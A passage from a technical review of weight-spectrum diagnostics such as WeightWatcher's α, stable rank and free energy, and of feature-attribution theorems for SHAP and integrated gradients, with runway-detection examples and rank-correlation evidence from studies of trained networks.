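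WeightWatcher chooses λmin automatically by fitting α from different starting points and keeping the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. For the heavy tail in the table, it is 0.20 with a start at 3 and 0.33 with a start at 6, so WeightWatcher would choose 3. This rule makes the result reproducible, but two quite different starting points can fit almost equally well, as Martin and Hinrichs show for a layer of VGG19, an image classifier. They describe such near-ties as not uncommon.

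There may be a more basic problem, because the estimator returns a value of α for any list of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. If they do, the estimate should barely change with the range of eigenvalues included. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) used this as a test in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. They found no evidence that power-law tails are a general feature of weight matrices, and concluded that a fitted exponent is only a heuristic for describing spectra. However, they narrowly failed to reject a power law (p = 0.059) for the VGG19 layer that Martin and Hinrichs use as their illustration. Martin and Hinrichs argue that negative findings of this kind are likely when researchers do not estimate α and λmin jointly.

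Both sides could be right about their own fits, and α can still be a useful, though incomplete, description if the power law is only approximate. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the ends of the fitted range can change α while the concentration of the spectrum in its largest values stays almost the same. Two layers with similar α can also have quite different leading eigenvalues.

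The user can also choose another curve, such as a power law with an exponential cut-off. According to PyPI's page, the ordinary fit overestimates α when the tail has such a cut-off, and users should look at the plot of each spectrum as well as at α. The software version also matters. Version 0.7.7 came out in February 2026, but 85% of downloads in a recent quarter were still of version 0.7.5.5, according to pepy.tech's *weightwatcher* page. An assurance case that reports α should therefore state the version, the type of fit, λmin, and the number of eigenvalues in the tail.

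### Labels and the disputed range

WeightWatcher describes a layer as under-trained if its α is too high and over-trained if its α is too low. The reasoning is that training builds up correlations, which make the tail heavier, and that an extremely heavy tail means the layer has absorbed accidental details of the training data. There is broad agreement on the lower limit, 2, but not on the upper one.

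In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) treat 2 as a hard boundary and set the upper limit loosely at 5 or 6, partly because that limit depends on the shape of the matrix. Preen and Smith (2026) use a much narrower range in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*.

| Source | Well-trained layer | Below the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
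| Martin and Hinrichs | 2 to 6, ideally 2 | Over-fit | Under-fit |
| Prakash and Martin | 2 to 5 or 6, ideally 2 | Over-fit | Close to random |
| Preen and Smith | 2 to 4 | Over-fit | Under-trained or close to random |
| PyPI | Close to 2 | Over-trained, if the average over all layers is below 2 | No fixed limit; values above 8 usually discarded as spurious |

The disagreement over the upper limit affects how ordinary networks are judged. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average test accuracy of 96.8%. The six layers had average α values ranging from 3.8 to 4.8. All six are within the range of 2 to 6, but five would count as under-trained if the upper limit were 4.

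An α between 2 and 6 does not prove that a layer has been trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of random starting weights for a 512 by 512 layer, and a small share had an α in that range. The label alone would not reveal such a case, but the plots recommended on the PyPI page might, because a random layer should match the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Averages over layers can also mislead. If one layer has an α of 1.5 and another has 6.5, the average is 4, which is inside every numerical range in the table, although neither layer is. Martin and Hinrichs found a mixture like this in the language model Llama-65b, where many layers were above 6 and a few below 2. In another model, Falcon-40b, all the layers were between 2 and 6. Martin and Hinrichs hypothesize that the low-α layers in Llama had to compensate for layers that had learned too little.

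Calling a layer "over-trained" is a prediction about the network's errors, based on the shape of one matrix's spectrum, and it needs support from experiments. WeightWatcher does not measure errors, so its labels do not mean the same as underfitting and overfitting.

### Correlation traps

In a second test, WeightWatcher first moves every entry of W to a random position in the matrix. This keeps the same set of numbers but destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the shuffled matrix should have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum even if the original had a heavy tail. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix that lies clearly beyond the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum.

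A later paper, *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), gives the most detailed account. WeightWatcher rescales the shuffled spectrum, estimates σ from the main body of eigenvalues, and calculates λ₊. It then counts the eigenvalues that exceed λ₊ by more than a margin for the chance variation expected in a matrix of that size. Because each shuffle is different, Prakash and Martin repeat the test (50 times per layer in one experiment) and look for outliers that persist.

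Such outliers can arise from the values of the weights themselves, for example from a small shift shared by all of them. If the weights of the 1,536 by 384 layer have a standard deviation of 1 but a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, shuffling cannot change that mean, and random matrix theory predicts an eigenvalue at about 5.2, far above the edge at 2.25. A single large weight can also produce an outlier, but in this layer it would have to exceed about 28 standard deviations. Prakash and Martin found that neither explanation fully accounted for the traps in their own example. Subtracting each layer's mean reduced the average count only from 38.2 to 36.4, and zeroing the largest weights in each layer, one for each trap, reduced it to 22.8.

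The name comes from a conjecture that the anomaly "traps" correlations and stops them from forming a proper tail. It is uncertain how much one can infer about a network from a trap. According to PyPI's page, such layers "have not been trained properly", but Martin and Hinrichs are more careful. They say they do not fully understand where traps come from, and note that a shift in the mean may be harmless. Prakash and Martin distinguish traps that harm test performance, traps that support useful predictions, and traps with no noticeable effect.

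The weights alone are not enough to tell these apart. Prakash and Martin first run random inputs through the network with and without each trap and measure how much the outputs change. This ranks the traps by influence without using real data. To find out whether a trap is harmful, they remove it and measure the error on labelled test examples. For the runway network, an engineer could use the trap count to decide which layers to investigate first, but would need labelled runway images to test whether removing a trap makes the predicted corners more or less accurate.

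### Stable rank

WeightWatcher also reports the stable rank, which needs no curve. It is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, or equivalently

‖W‖F² / ‖W‖₂²,

where ‖W‖F² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. It estimates how many directions the layer uses to a substantial degree. Ordinary rank counts every direction with an eigenvalue above zero, however tiny, so slight noise can raise it to the maximum.

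In the hand-sized network, the first matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 2. The second also has an ordinary rank of 2, but its stable rank is 7.5/6.55, or about 1.1, because one eigenvalue is much larger than the other. For the 1,536 by 384 layer with random weights, the eigenvalues average 1 and the largest is about 2.25, so the stable rank is about 384/2.25 = 171. If training raised the largest eigenvalue to 24 without changing the sum, the stable rank would fall to 16.

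Preen and Smith interpret a high stable rank as a sign that a layer is still close to random and has spare capacity for memorising examples. Stable rank does not require choosing λmin, which avoids the main weakness of α, but it depends heavily on a single eigenvalue and does not describe the shape of the rest of the tail. It also depends on layer size, so a stable rank of 16 means something different for a layer with 20 eigenvalues than for one with 384.

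### Diagnostics that need data or the training run

Developers who still have the data can measure overfitting directly by plotting the loss on the training examples and on a held-out validation set during training. If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, they usually stop training or return to an earlier version of the model.

The same comparison on finished networks gives the generalisation gap, which is the error on test data minus the error on training data. The two runway networks that Valentin and colleagues trained have gaps in mean error of 2.8 and 5.7 pixels. Pixels are the units that matter for the aircraft's position, and no known formula converts α into them. But the curves and gaps are only as reliable as the held-out images.

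Layer diagnostics and validation loss can favour different models. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares language models that have a standard normalisation step with models that use a bounded function instead. In one setting, with 118 million tokens of training text, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an α below 6, compared with 63.6% of the standard model's. Counting layers below 6 would therefore favour the modified model, but its validation loss was 27.9% worse.

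Other monitors record the network's inner workings during training, often to detect vanishing gradients. The training algorithm calculates gradients backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies them by a factor. If ten layers each pass back a quarter of what they receive, the first layer gets less than a millionth of the original gradient and hardly learns. Neurogebra's *Training Observatory*, the documentation of a small machine-learning library, describes a setting that logs gradient sizes and weight statistics for each layer, so that developers can notice the problem early enough to change the design.

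Layer diagnostics also look for inactive units, which are ReLU neurons that output zero for every input in the data. Their gradients are then zero too, so training cannot revive them directly. Neurogebra's *Observatory Pro* gives a sample warning for a layer in which 62% of the outputs are zero. The warning is worded as "possible", which is appropriate because healthy ReLU neurons also output zero for many inputs.

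WeightWatcher can miss a neuron that always outputs zero, because it leaves out the biases. In the two-cue runway network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), changing the bias inside the ReLU from 1 to 0 makes the neuron output zero for every combination of cues. The network then outputs "runway" even when neither cue is present. The weight matrices stay the same, so their spectra do too. Monitoring the neuron's outputs would reveal the problem on the first batch of images.

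### Information missing from the weights

WeightWatcher has no access to the inputs, the task or the operational design domain. The spectrum also does not depend on the order of the outputs. WᵀW is a sum with one term for each row of W, so reordering the rows does not change it. Swapping the two rows of the last matrix in the hand-sized network changes the outputs from 6 and −12 to −12 and 6, and the answer from "runway" to "no runway". Every eigenvalue stays the same, although the network is now wrong wherever it used to be right and a single labelled image could reveal the error.

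The spectrum also can't be used to tell a sound reason from a spurious feature. A detector that learned to respond to threshold stripes and one that learned to respond to a nearby building both have correlations in their weights, and either could produce a heavy tail. Every layer of the detector trained only on X-Plane images could have an α between 2 and 6, even though the detector did poorly on images from other sources.

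The more accurate of Valentin and colleagues' two networks was pretrained on general images before it was trained on runways, and some of the structure in its spectra probably comes from that pretraining. A healthy α in an early layer might therefore reflect good pretraining on everyday objects, and be little help in judging whether the runway training was long enough.

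## Mathematical results on attribution and on weight spectra

A theorem is the strongest evidence available about input attribution or weight-spectrum diagnostics, but it covers only networks that meet its assumptions. The main theorems about attribution concern which scores satisfy a few reasonable-looking rules, and which questions cannot be answered from them. The results on weight spectra are attempts to explain why a spectrum should relate to errors on new data, and they depend much more on approximation.

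### The axioms behind Shapley values and integrated gradients

Both methods satisfy four rules, or axioms. For an input x and a baseline x′:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Null player:** a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

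In game theory, the Shapley value is the only way to divide a payoff among players that satisfies these rules. The theorem assumes a known payoff v(S) for every set S of players, but for a neural network the payoff depends on how the user treats missing features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the interventional and conditional versions with a third, baseline SHAP, which fills in missing features from one reference input. Each version has its own payoff, and therefore its own unique Shapley values. In the conditional version, the payoff is the expected output given the known features. Knowing about the edge lines can change that expectation even if the network ignores them, so the conditional version can credit them without breaking the null-player rule.

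Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness result. Among methods that add up gradients along a path, Sundararajan and colleagues identify the straight line as the only path that always preserves symmetry. Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation still disagree on the two-cue network at (1, 3) because they apply symmetry differently. The Shapley calculation treats the cues as interchangeable, since either alone is enough. The symmetry rule for integrated gradients requires equal scores only when the inputs also have equal values, so it does not apply at (1, 3).

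Uniqueness therefore means that the scores are fully determined once an engineer has fixed the payoff, but it does not show that the payoff was the right one. The null-player rule gives a score of zero to any input that never changes the payoff, but a zero score does not show that the network ignores the input. For example, a building might raise the output when haze half hides it but have no effect when it is absent or in plain view. If the building is absent from the baseline, its score in a clear image can be zero even though the network depends on it.

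### Why complete scores can fail on local questions

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some questions about a model's behaviour, complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing.

Two small functions illustrate the idea of the proof. Let x be the contrast of the threshold stripes, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.6. Network A outputs x. Network B outputs 5x up to a contrast of 0.2 and 1.2 − x beyond it. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the actual contrast, so by completeness, x receives a score of 0.6 in both networks. But if glare lowers the contrast to 0.5, A's output falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 0.7.

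Any rule that uses the score to predict whether the output will fall receives the same score for both networks, so it must predict a fall with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs. If the output is a function of the stripes plus a function of the other inputs, the stripes' score depends only on how much their own function differs from its value at the baseline.

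The argument requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions like both A and B. ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent piecewise linear functions. Second, the question must concern behaviour near the input, with the baseline far enough away for the function to bend in between. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient is +1 for A and −1 for B, which correctly describes the effect of a slight change in contrast, though saturation can make it useless for a larger one.

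This worst-case result over a class of models means that the score alone cannot justify the prediction, although SHAP may still perform better than chance on typical trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the task concretely and then evaluate the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For A and B, one extra run at a contrast of 0.5 answers the question. Such tests cover only the values tried, unless the engineer also knows a limit on how fast the output can change.

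### Objections to the axioms

One response is to blame the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read the impossibility result as a consequence of very general assumptions, and argue that completeness and the null-player rule are too restrictive. They show that, for a smooth function, any attribution satisfying these two rules and linearity has the form

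φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where x₀ is any chosen point, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and R is what remains of f after subtracting its straight-line approximation at x₀. The proof splits f into a constant, a linear part and R. The constant scores zero, and the rules completely determine the scores of the linear part.

If f is nearly linear, R is small and every such method gives almost the same scores as gradient × input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore suggest that these methods may share the weaknesses of gradient × input, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector. But their bound on the last term grows with the curvature of f, so it is loose where a network bends sharply. For the two-cue network at (1, 1), integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5), while the first term is (1, 1) if x₀ lies before the bend and (0, 0) if it lies after.

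Their alternative keeps linearity and builds attributions up from very simple functions. One version, for two inputs between 0 and 1, scores each feature by the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its range. At (1, 1), this gives (1, 1) for the network in which either cue is enough and (0.5, 0.5) for the one that needs both, whereas integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives both networks the same scores. But because the method gives up the null-player rule, a network that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1 also scores (1, 1).

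*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features nearly always occur together, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair. The four-line proof depends on the Rashomon property, that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one training run produces a detector that relies more on the stripes and another produces one that relies more on the edge lines. Faithful rankings of the two detectors would put these features in different orders, so they would not be stable. The paper includes a proof checked in Lean. Anyone who ranks correlated cues in an assurance case should therefore expect the order to change after retraining, even if the test score does not.

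### How hard exact Shapley values are to compute

The runway network has 2²⁵⁶ sets of patches, too many to enumerate, and a fast algorithm that computes exact SHAP scores without enumeration is unlikely to exist for neural networks in general. Completeness gives a short argument for networks with yes-or-no inputs. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula by outputting 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. If fair coin tosses fill in missing inputs, the SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output over all possible inputs. That average is the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula, so anyone who could compute exact scores quickly could also count those inputs quickly. This makes computing exact scores #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as this kind of counting, and computer scientists regard #P-hard problems as even harder than NP-hard ones. *Verified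 SHAP* (2026), which cites the hardness result, looks for provable bounds on the scores instead.

This argument does not work for baseline SHAP, whose scores add up to a difference between just two outputs. Marzouk and colleagues nevertheless prove that baseline SHAP is hard for several kinds of neural network. For linear regression and decision trees, efficient algorithms exist for baseline and interventional SHAP under a wide range of input distributions, but conditional SHAP is NP-hard even when the distribution is a finite data set. For collections of trees, baseline and interventional SHAP are tractable when the trees' outputs are added up for regression but hard when the trees vote on a class.

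Hardness results describe how the required computation grows in the worst case, so exact values may still be feasible for a small or specially structured network. For large networks, practitioners use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, but Marzouk and colleagues point out that these have no formal guarantees.

### How SETOL arrives at α = 2

Layer diagnostics have no agreed axioms. The most ambitious attempt to explain these diagnostics is the semi-empirical theory of learning (SETOL) of Martin and Hinrichs. They borrow the term "semi-empirical" from physics and chemistry, where it describes theories that combine derivation with heuristic assumptions and measured quantities. One example is a 1935 formula for the binding energy of atomic nuclei, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid.

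In outline, the theory proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the trained network as a teacher, and ask how closely random student networks would agree with it.
2. Consider one weight matrix at a time, and use approximations from statistical mechanics to make the average over students manageable.
3. Keep only the directions in the tail of the weight spectrum, on the assumption that they carry what generalises.
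4. Require the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues to add up to about zero, so that their product is about 1. Martin and Hinrichs call this the ERG condition, after the exact renormalisation group in physics.
5. Let the matrix become infinitely large, and calculate the layer's quality from a model of its spectrum.

Martin and Hinrichs list the ERG condition among their simplifying assumptions, and several of their spectral models are heuristic. The condition alone also does not single out α = 2. In an exact power law, the average of ln(λ/λmin) is 1/(α − 1), so for any α above 1, the values of ln λ sum to zero when λmin = exp(−1/(α − 1)). This λmin is 0.37 for α = 2 and 0.61 for α = 3.

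The value α = 2 comes mainly from observation. Martin and Hinrichs describe it as the exponent empirically associated with the best learning, and find that α and the ERG condition agree well in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained models. This agreement supports the theory but does not prove that a layer with α = 2 generalises best.

### What diverges at 2

They also describe α = 2 as an apparent phase boundary between generalisation and overfitting. Mathematically, the mean eigenvalue diverges there. For a density proportional to λ^(−α) above λmin, the mean is λmin(α − 1)/(α − 2) when α > 2 and infinite otherwise. It is twice λmin at α = 3 and 11 times λmin at α = 2.1. The variance is already infinite at α = 3.

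This affects step 5, which summarises the spectrum with a function called the R-transform. Its first two coefficients are the mean and the variance, and with an infinite tail the variance becomes infinite well before α reaches 2. Martin and Hinrichs also work with a truncated tail, for which both are finite.

In a real layer, the eigenvalues are finite and their mean is the average squared weight. The exponent α instead determines how far the largest eigenvalue stands out. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the largest is typically around n^(1/(α − 1)) times λmin. For n = 100, this is about 3 times λmin at α = 5, 10 times at α = 3 and 100 times at α = 2. When α is below 2, a few eigenvalues can have a larger sum than all the others combined. The calculation does not address whether this harms predictions on new data.

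### A random-matrix model with heavy tails

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) tries to derive heavy tails instead of fitting them. In ordinary random matrices, eigenvalues repel each other and rarely lie close together. The paper's high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur model weakens this repulsion. The joint density of N eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for each pair, where κ controls the strength of the repulsion. The spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law as κ grows without limit, and its tail becomes heavier as κ shrinks, even if no single weight is unusually large.

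In this model, κ depends on the structure of the matrix. It is largest for a symmetric matrix with no special structure and 0 for a diagonal one. The derivation assumes a particular probability density for trained features as an ansatz, a proposed form that is then tested against data. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cut-off. Every moment of such a spectrum is finite, so none diverges at α = 2.

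Hodgkinson and colleagues interpret a smaller κ as a stronger built-in bias of the model and thus, in line with earlier conjectures, as a sign of better generalisation. The link to generalisation is their interpretation and not part of the theorem.

### Free energy from the final layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects the weight spectrum to the marginal likelihood, an established statistical measure. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training answers when the earlier layers' features are fixed and the final-layer weights are random. The free energy is its negative logarithm, so a lower free energy is better.

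Calculating it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming interpolation, which means that the network reproduces its training answers exactly. If Φ holds the final features for all training examples and Y the answers, then ΦW = Y, and they also assume that W is the smallest set of weights that achieves this. W then contains enough information about Φ and Y to replace them in the formula, apart from terms that cancel when two models share the same training data. For m outputs, what remains is

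F(W) = (c/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/c),

where c sets the expected size of the weights. With the c that minimises F, this becomes a constant plus ½ ln(A/G), where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. If all the eigenvalues are equal, A/G is 1 and the extra term is zero. The last matrix of the hand-sized network has eigenvalues of about 5.83 and 0.17, so A = 3, G = 1 and the term is 0.55. Uneven eigenvalues raise the free energy.

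The table gives the rank correlations with accuracy. The theory predicts negative correlations for the free energy. Negative correlations for α would mean that models with heavier tails tend to be more accurate.

| Models | Accuracy measure | Free energy | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torchvision image classifiers, without the next two groups | ImageNet, top five guesses | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| Torchvision models with dropout before the final layer | Same | 0.00 | −0.08 |
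| Vision transformers | Same | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Six Pythia language models | LAMBADA | −0.66 | – |
| Six Qwen3.5 language models | MMLU-Pro | −0.77 | – |

(Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off neurons.) The first row is the best evidence for the free energy. With only six models, rank correlations as strong as those in the last two rows would arise by chance about 18% and 10% of the time. Models in a family also tend to improve with size, so the free energy could be tracking size. The theory also applies less well to the language models, because large language models often do not fit their training data exactly and the version of the formula used for them does not strictly allow comparisons between models of different widths. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their finding that α is a poor predictor is somewhat more credible because Mahoney, a founder of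 the heavy-tailed theory, is a co-author.

They also followed single models through training. For ResNet50, an image classifier, the free energy tracked the test error, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two data sets. But they set c from the training stage with the lowest test error, so this result needed test data. When they recalculated c from the weights at each stage, the correlation was poor. For two Pythia models, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and either choice of c worked.

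### Which way better models move

Wilson and colleagues define heaviness as h = κ/β, where β is the rate of the exponential cut-off. At fixed κ, changing β multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, so h measures the size of the weights and has no effect on α. There is an optimal h, so heavier tails are not always better, although the paper's title suggests they are. ResNet50 had its lowest test error close to this optimum.

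Once h is optimal, raising κ lowers the free energy. β must then also rise, and the spectrum narrows relative to its mean. From the model's first two moments, the variance divided by the squared mean is γ + 2γ/κ, where γ is the ratio of columns to rows. For a 1,536 by 384 layer, this is 0.75 at κ = 1, 0.30 at κ = 10 and 0.25 under the Marchenko–Pastur law. During training of the Pythia models, κ rose as the test error fell.

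Better models therefore move towards the random-matrix spectrum, which is the opposite of what Hodgkinson and colleagues suggested about κ. Wilson and colleagues explain that random weights generally cannot reproduce a complex training set. Among the networks that do reproduce it, the free energy favours the one whose spectrum departs least from Marchenko–Pastur. On this view, fitting the data requires some departure, but departing further does not make the model better.

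The restriction to networks that fit the data is essential. In an experiment with randomly shuffled labels, the free energy followed the test loss once the network had fitted its training set, but it could not distinguish trained from untrained networks. This is because the formula gives even an untrained final layer the lowest possible value if its weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length.

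### Claims these theorems could support

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this image and its output for a stated baseline. As the haze example showed, it does not support the claim that the runway network ignores a building with a score of zero. Developers could better support that claim by running the network with the building present, absent and partly hidden, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

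A reviewer can use the impossibility theorem to reject an assurance case's inference from "the stripes have a high SHAP score" to "the output will fall if the stripes fade" without looking at any maps. The developers could repair this step by proving that their network never behaves like network B, but that proof would answer most of the question without the attribution. The hardness results support a more modest point. SHAP values for 256 patches are estimates, so the developers should report in the case how many samples they used and how much the scores vary between runs.

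SETOL can give an engineer a reason to investigate a layer, but it relies on too many approximations to justify accepting one. By the theorem of Wilson and colleagues, if two networks have learned the same data exactly and meet the theorem's other assumptions, the one with the lower free energy has the higher marginal likelihood. The runway network's final layer has only four eigenvalues, which are too few to estimate α but enough to calculate the free energy. However, the free energy did not predict accuracy for vision transformers, which work on image patches as the runway network does. Rescaling can also change a layer's spectrum without changing any output. Even a sound comparison would show only which network is likely to be better, and engineers would still need labelled runway images to check the claim that the predicted corners are accurate to within two pixels.

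## Correlations across collections of trained networks

Because the theories behind layer diagnostics rely on many approximations, most of the evidence for them is statistical. Researchers take a collection of trained networks of known accuracy, compute a metric from each network's weights, and check whether the metric ranks the networks in order of accuracy.

Researchers often use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to measure how well a metric ranks networks by accuracy. For every pair of networks, they check whether the one with the better metric value is also more accurate. τ is the share of pairs where this is true minus the share where it is false, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. In a small collection, a high τ can arise by chance. Four networks have 24 possible orders, so a metric unrelated to accuracy has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking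 all four correctly.

### Public image classifiers

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) applied this method to public models, mainly image classifiers. It compared two measures of weight size, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, with two metrics that also use the tail exponent α. The more prominent of these two is weighted alpha, the average over a network's layers of α log λmax, where λmax is a layer's largest eigenvalue. Lower values of all four metrics are supposed to be better. Unlike α, weighted alpha depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling a layer's weights multiplies λmax by four, which adds about 0.6α to that layer's term with a base-10 logarithm.

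The best results came from four well-known series of classifiers, with four to 19 models each. Weighted alpha had a τ of 0.89 to 1.00. The spectral norm, which needs no power-law fit, did equally well in three of the series but worse in the largest, with a τ of 0.79 against 0.89. As with the free energy, size could explain part of these correlations, because models in these series differ mainly in depth and deeper ones are usually more accurate.

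A broader analysis summarises 108 of more than 400 models, including only series with at least five models and a positive correlation between the metric and test error. Excluding series with a negative correlation makes a metric look more reliable than it is. Martin and colleagues also removed two outliers by eye and dropped one series because it showed no trend with the norms.

Their supplementary tables are more informative, because they include some results that the summary's rules exclude. Over 27 combinations of model family and data set, weighted alpha has a median τ of 0.71. It beats the spectral norm in 16 combinations, loses in eight and ties in three. A few examples show the range:

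| Family and data set | Models | τ, spectral norm | τ, weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet | 19 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 12 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| VGG, ImageNet | 12 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 4 | −0.67 | 0.00 |
| ResNet, CUB-200-2011 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

The correlation depends on the choice of models. Weighted alpha had a τ of 0.93 on the smaller set of VGG models in the main analysis, but only 0.42 on these 12.

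Weighted alpha also misranked two early language models from OpenAI, GPT and GPT2-small. GPT2-small has the same number of layers as GPT but was trained on more and better data. Weighted alpha was nonetheless lower, and so better, for GPT (7.0, against 9.6 for GPT2-small), because some of GPT's layers had unusually small spectral norms. The plain average of α ranked the two correctly, but it was nearly the same for the three larger GPT2 models (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81, in order of increasing size). Martin and colleagues therefore use weighted alpha to compare well-trained models within a series and average α to detect poorly trained ones. An engineer with an unfamiliar model may not know which comparison applies.

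These correlations are all within families. Martin and colleagues did not pool the architectures into one ranking, and they advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

### Language models

In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) extended the method to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 360 of them to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), the width and the depth. They compared 28 metrics with the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality.

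Researchers designed many older metrics to predict the generalisation gap, but a smaller gap does not always mean a better network. Suppose network P has a training error of 10% and a gap of 2 points, while network Q has a training error of 3% and a gap of 5 points. P has the smaller gap, but its test error is 12% and Q's is 8%. Yang and colleagues found that norms tracked the gap well in practice but often ranked models in the reverse order of translation quality. Metrics based on the shape of the spectrum tracked quality better. When the team followed each model through training, the highest median correlation came from fitting an exponential curve, rather than a power law, to the spectrum.

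Heavier tails correlated with better translations among models trained with the best settings for their amount of data, but the relationship could reverse among poorly tuned models.

The team also tested 51 public models from families such as BERT and GPT2, and no metric had a particularly strong rank correlation. For this test, they assumed that larger models in a family were better, so even a metric that only tracked size would have scored well.

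### Simpson's paradox

A metric can rank networks correctly within every architecture and still give the wrong trend when someone pools them. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The following six networks are invented:

| Network | Average α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Shallow 2 | 3.0 | 82% |
| Shallow 3 | 3.5 | 80% |
| Deep 1 | 4.5 | 94% |
| Deep 2 | 5.0 | 92% |
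| Deep 3 | 5.5 | 90% |

Within each depth, a lower α always goes with higher accuracy, so τ is 1. Pooling the networks gives 15 pairs. The metric still ranks the six same-depth pairs correctly, but it ranks all nine mixed-depth pairs wrongly, because every deep network has both a higher α and a higher accuracy than every shallow one. The pooled τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. Depth is a confounder, meaning it affects both the metric and the accuracy. An engineer who chose the network with the lowest α would get 84% accuracy and reject three networks with at least 90%.

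Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found the same pattern in about 150 image classifiers from a contest on predicting generalisation. The contest had two tasks, with models grouped by depth. In the second task, with 54 models, average α showed the expected trend in all four groups, with τ between 0.25 and 0.87, but the trend reversed when they pooled the groups. The spectral norm showed the expected trend only in the pooled data. Within the groups, the more accurate models tended to have larger norms, although statistical learning theory suggests that smaller norms are better.

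Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha corrects for the paradox because it combines α with the spectral norm. It does so in the second task, but their results for the 96 models in the first task are much less favourable. There, τ for weighted alpha was between −0.10 and 0.06 in five of the six groups and −0.70 in the other, while τ for plain α stayed between 0.10 and 0.55. They suspect that many of these models were overtrained. They introduced average α as a quality metric after a preliminary look at the contest data, so its success there is not an independent test. They make no causal claim.

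Yang and colleagues also found that adding translation models trained with very high learning rates reversed the overall trend. In their grid of 24 small BERT models, one shape metric correctly ranked wider models as better but wrongly ranked shallower models as better too.

Martin and Mahoney co-wrote all three studies. Martin is affiliated with Calculation Consulting, which holds the copyright in WeightWatcher, and Peng worked there too. The studies use public models or release their code, and they report results that count against the metrics. Still, decisions such as which series to drop deserve closer scrutiny when the tool's developers make them.

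### Privacy leakage

Preen and Smith, who thank Martin for discussions, tested WeightWatcher on a different outcome, vulnerability to membership inference attacks. Someone making such an attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in a network's training data. Strong attacks take a lot of computation because they require training many similar networks for comparison. A metric computed from the weights alone could help a data custodian decide which models to examine first.

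They trained 44 simple networks on the CIFAR-10 images and 44 on a tabular data set, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They then attacked every network, using 64 comparison networks. The results below are Spearman rank correlations, which also run from −1 to 1. A positive value means that leakage rises with the measure. Overall success is how well the attack separates training records from others. The strict test counts the training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 outside records.

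| Measure | Overall, images | Overall, table data | Strict, images | Strict, table data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

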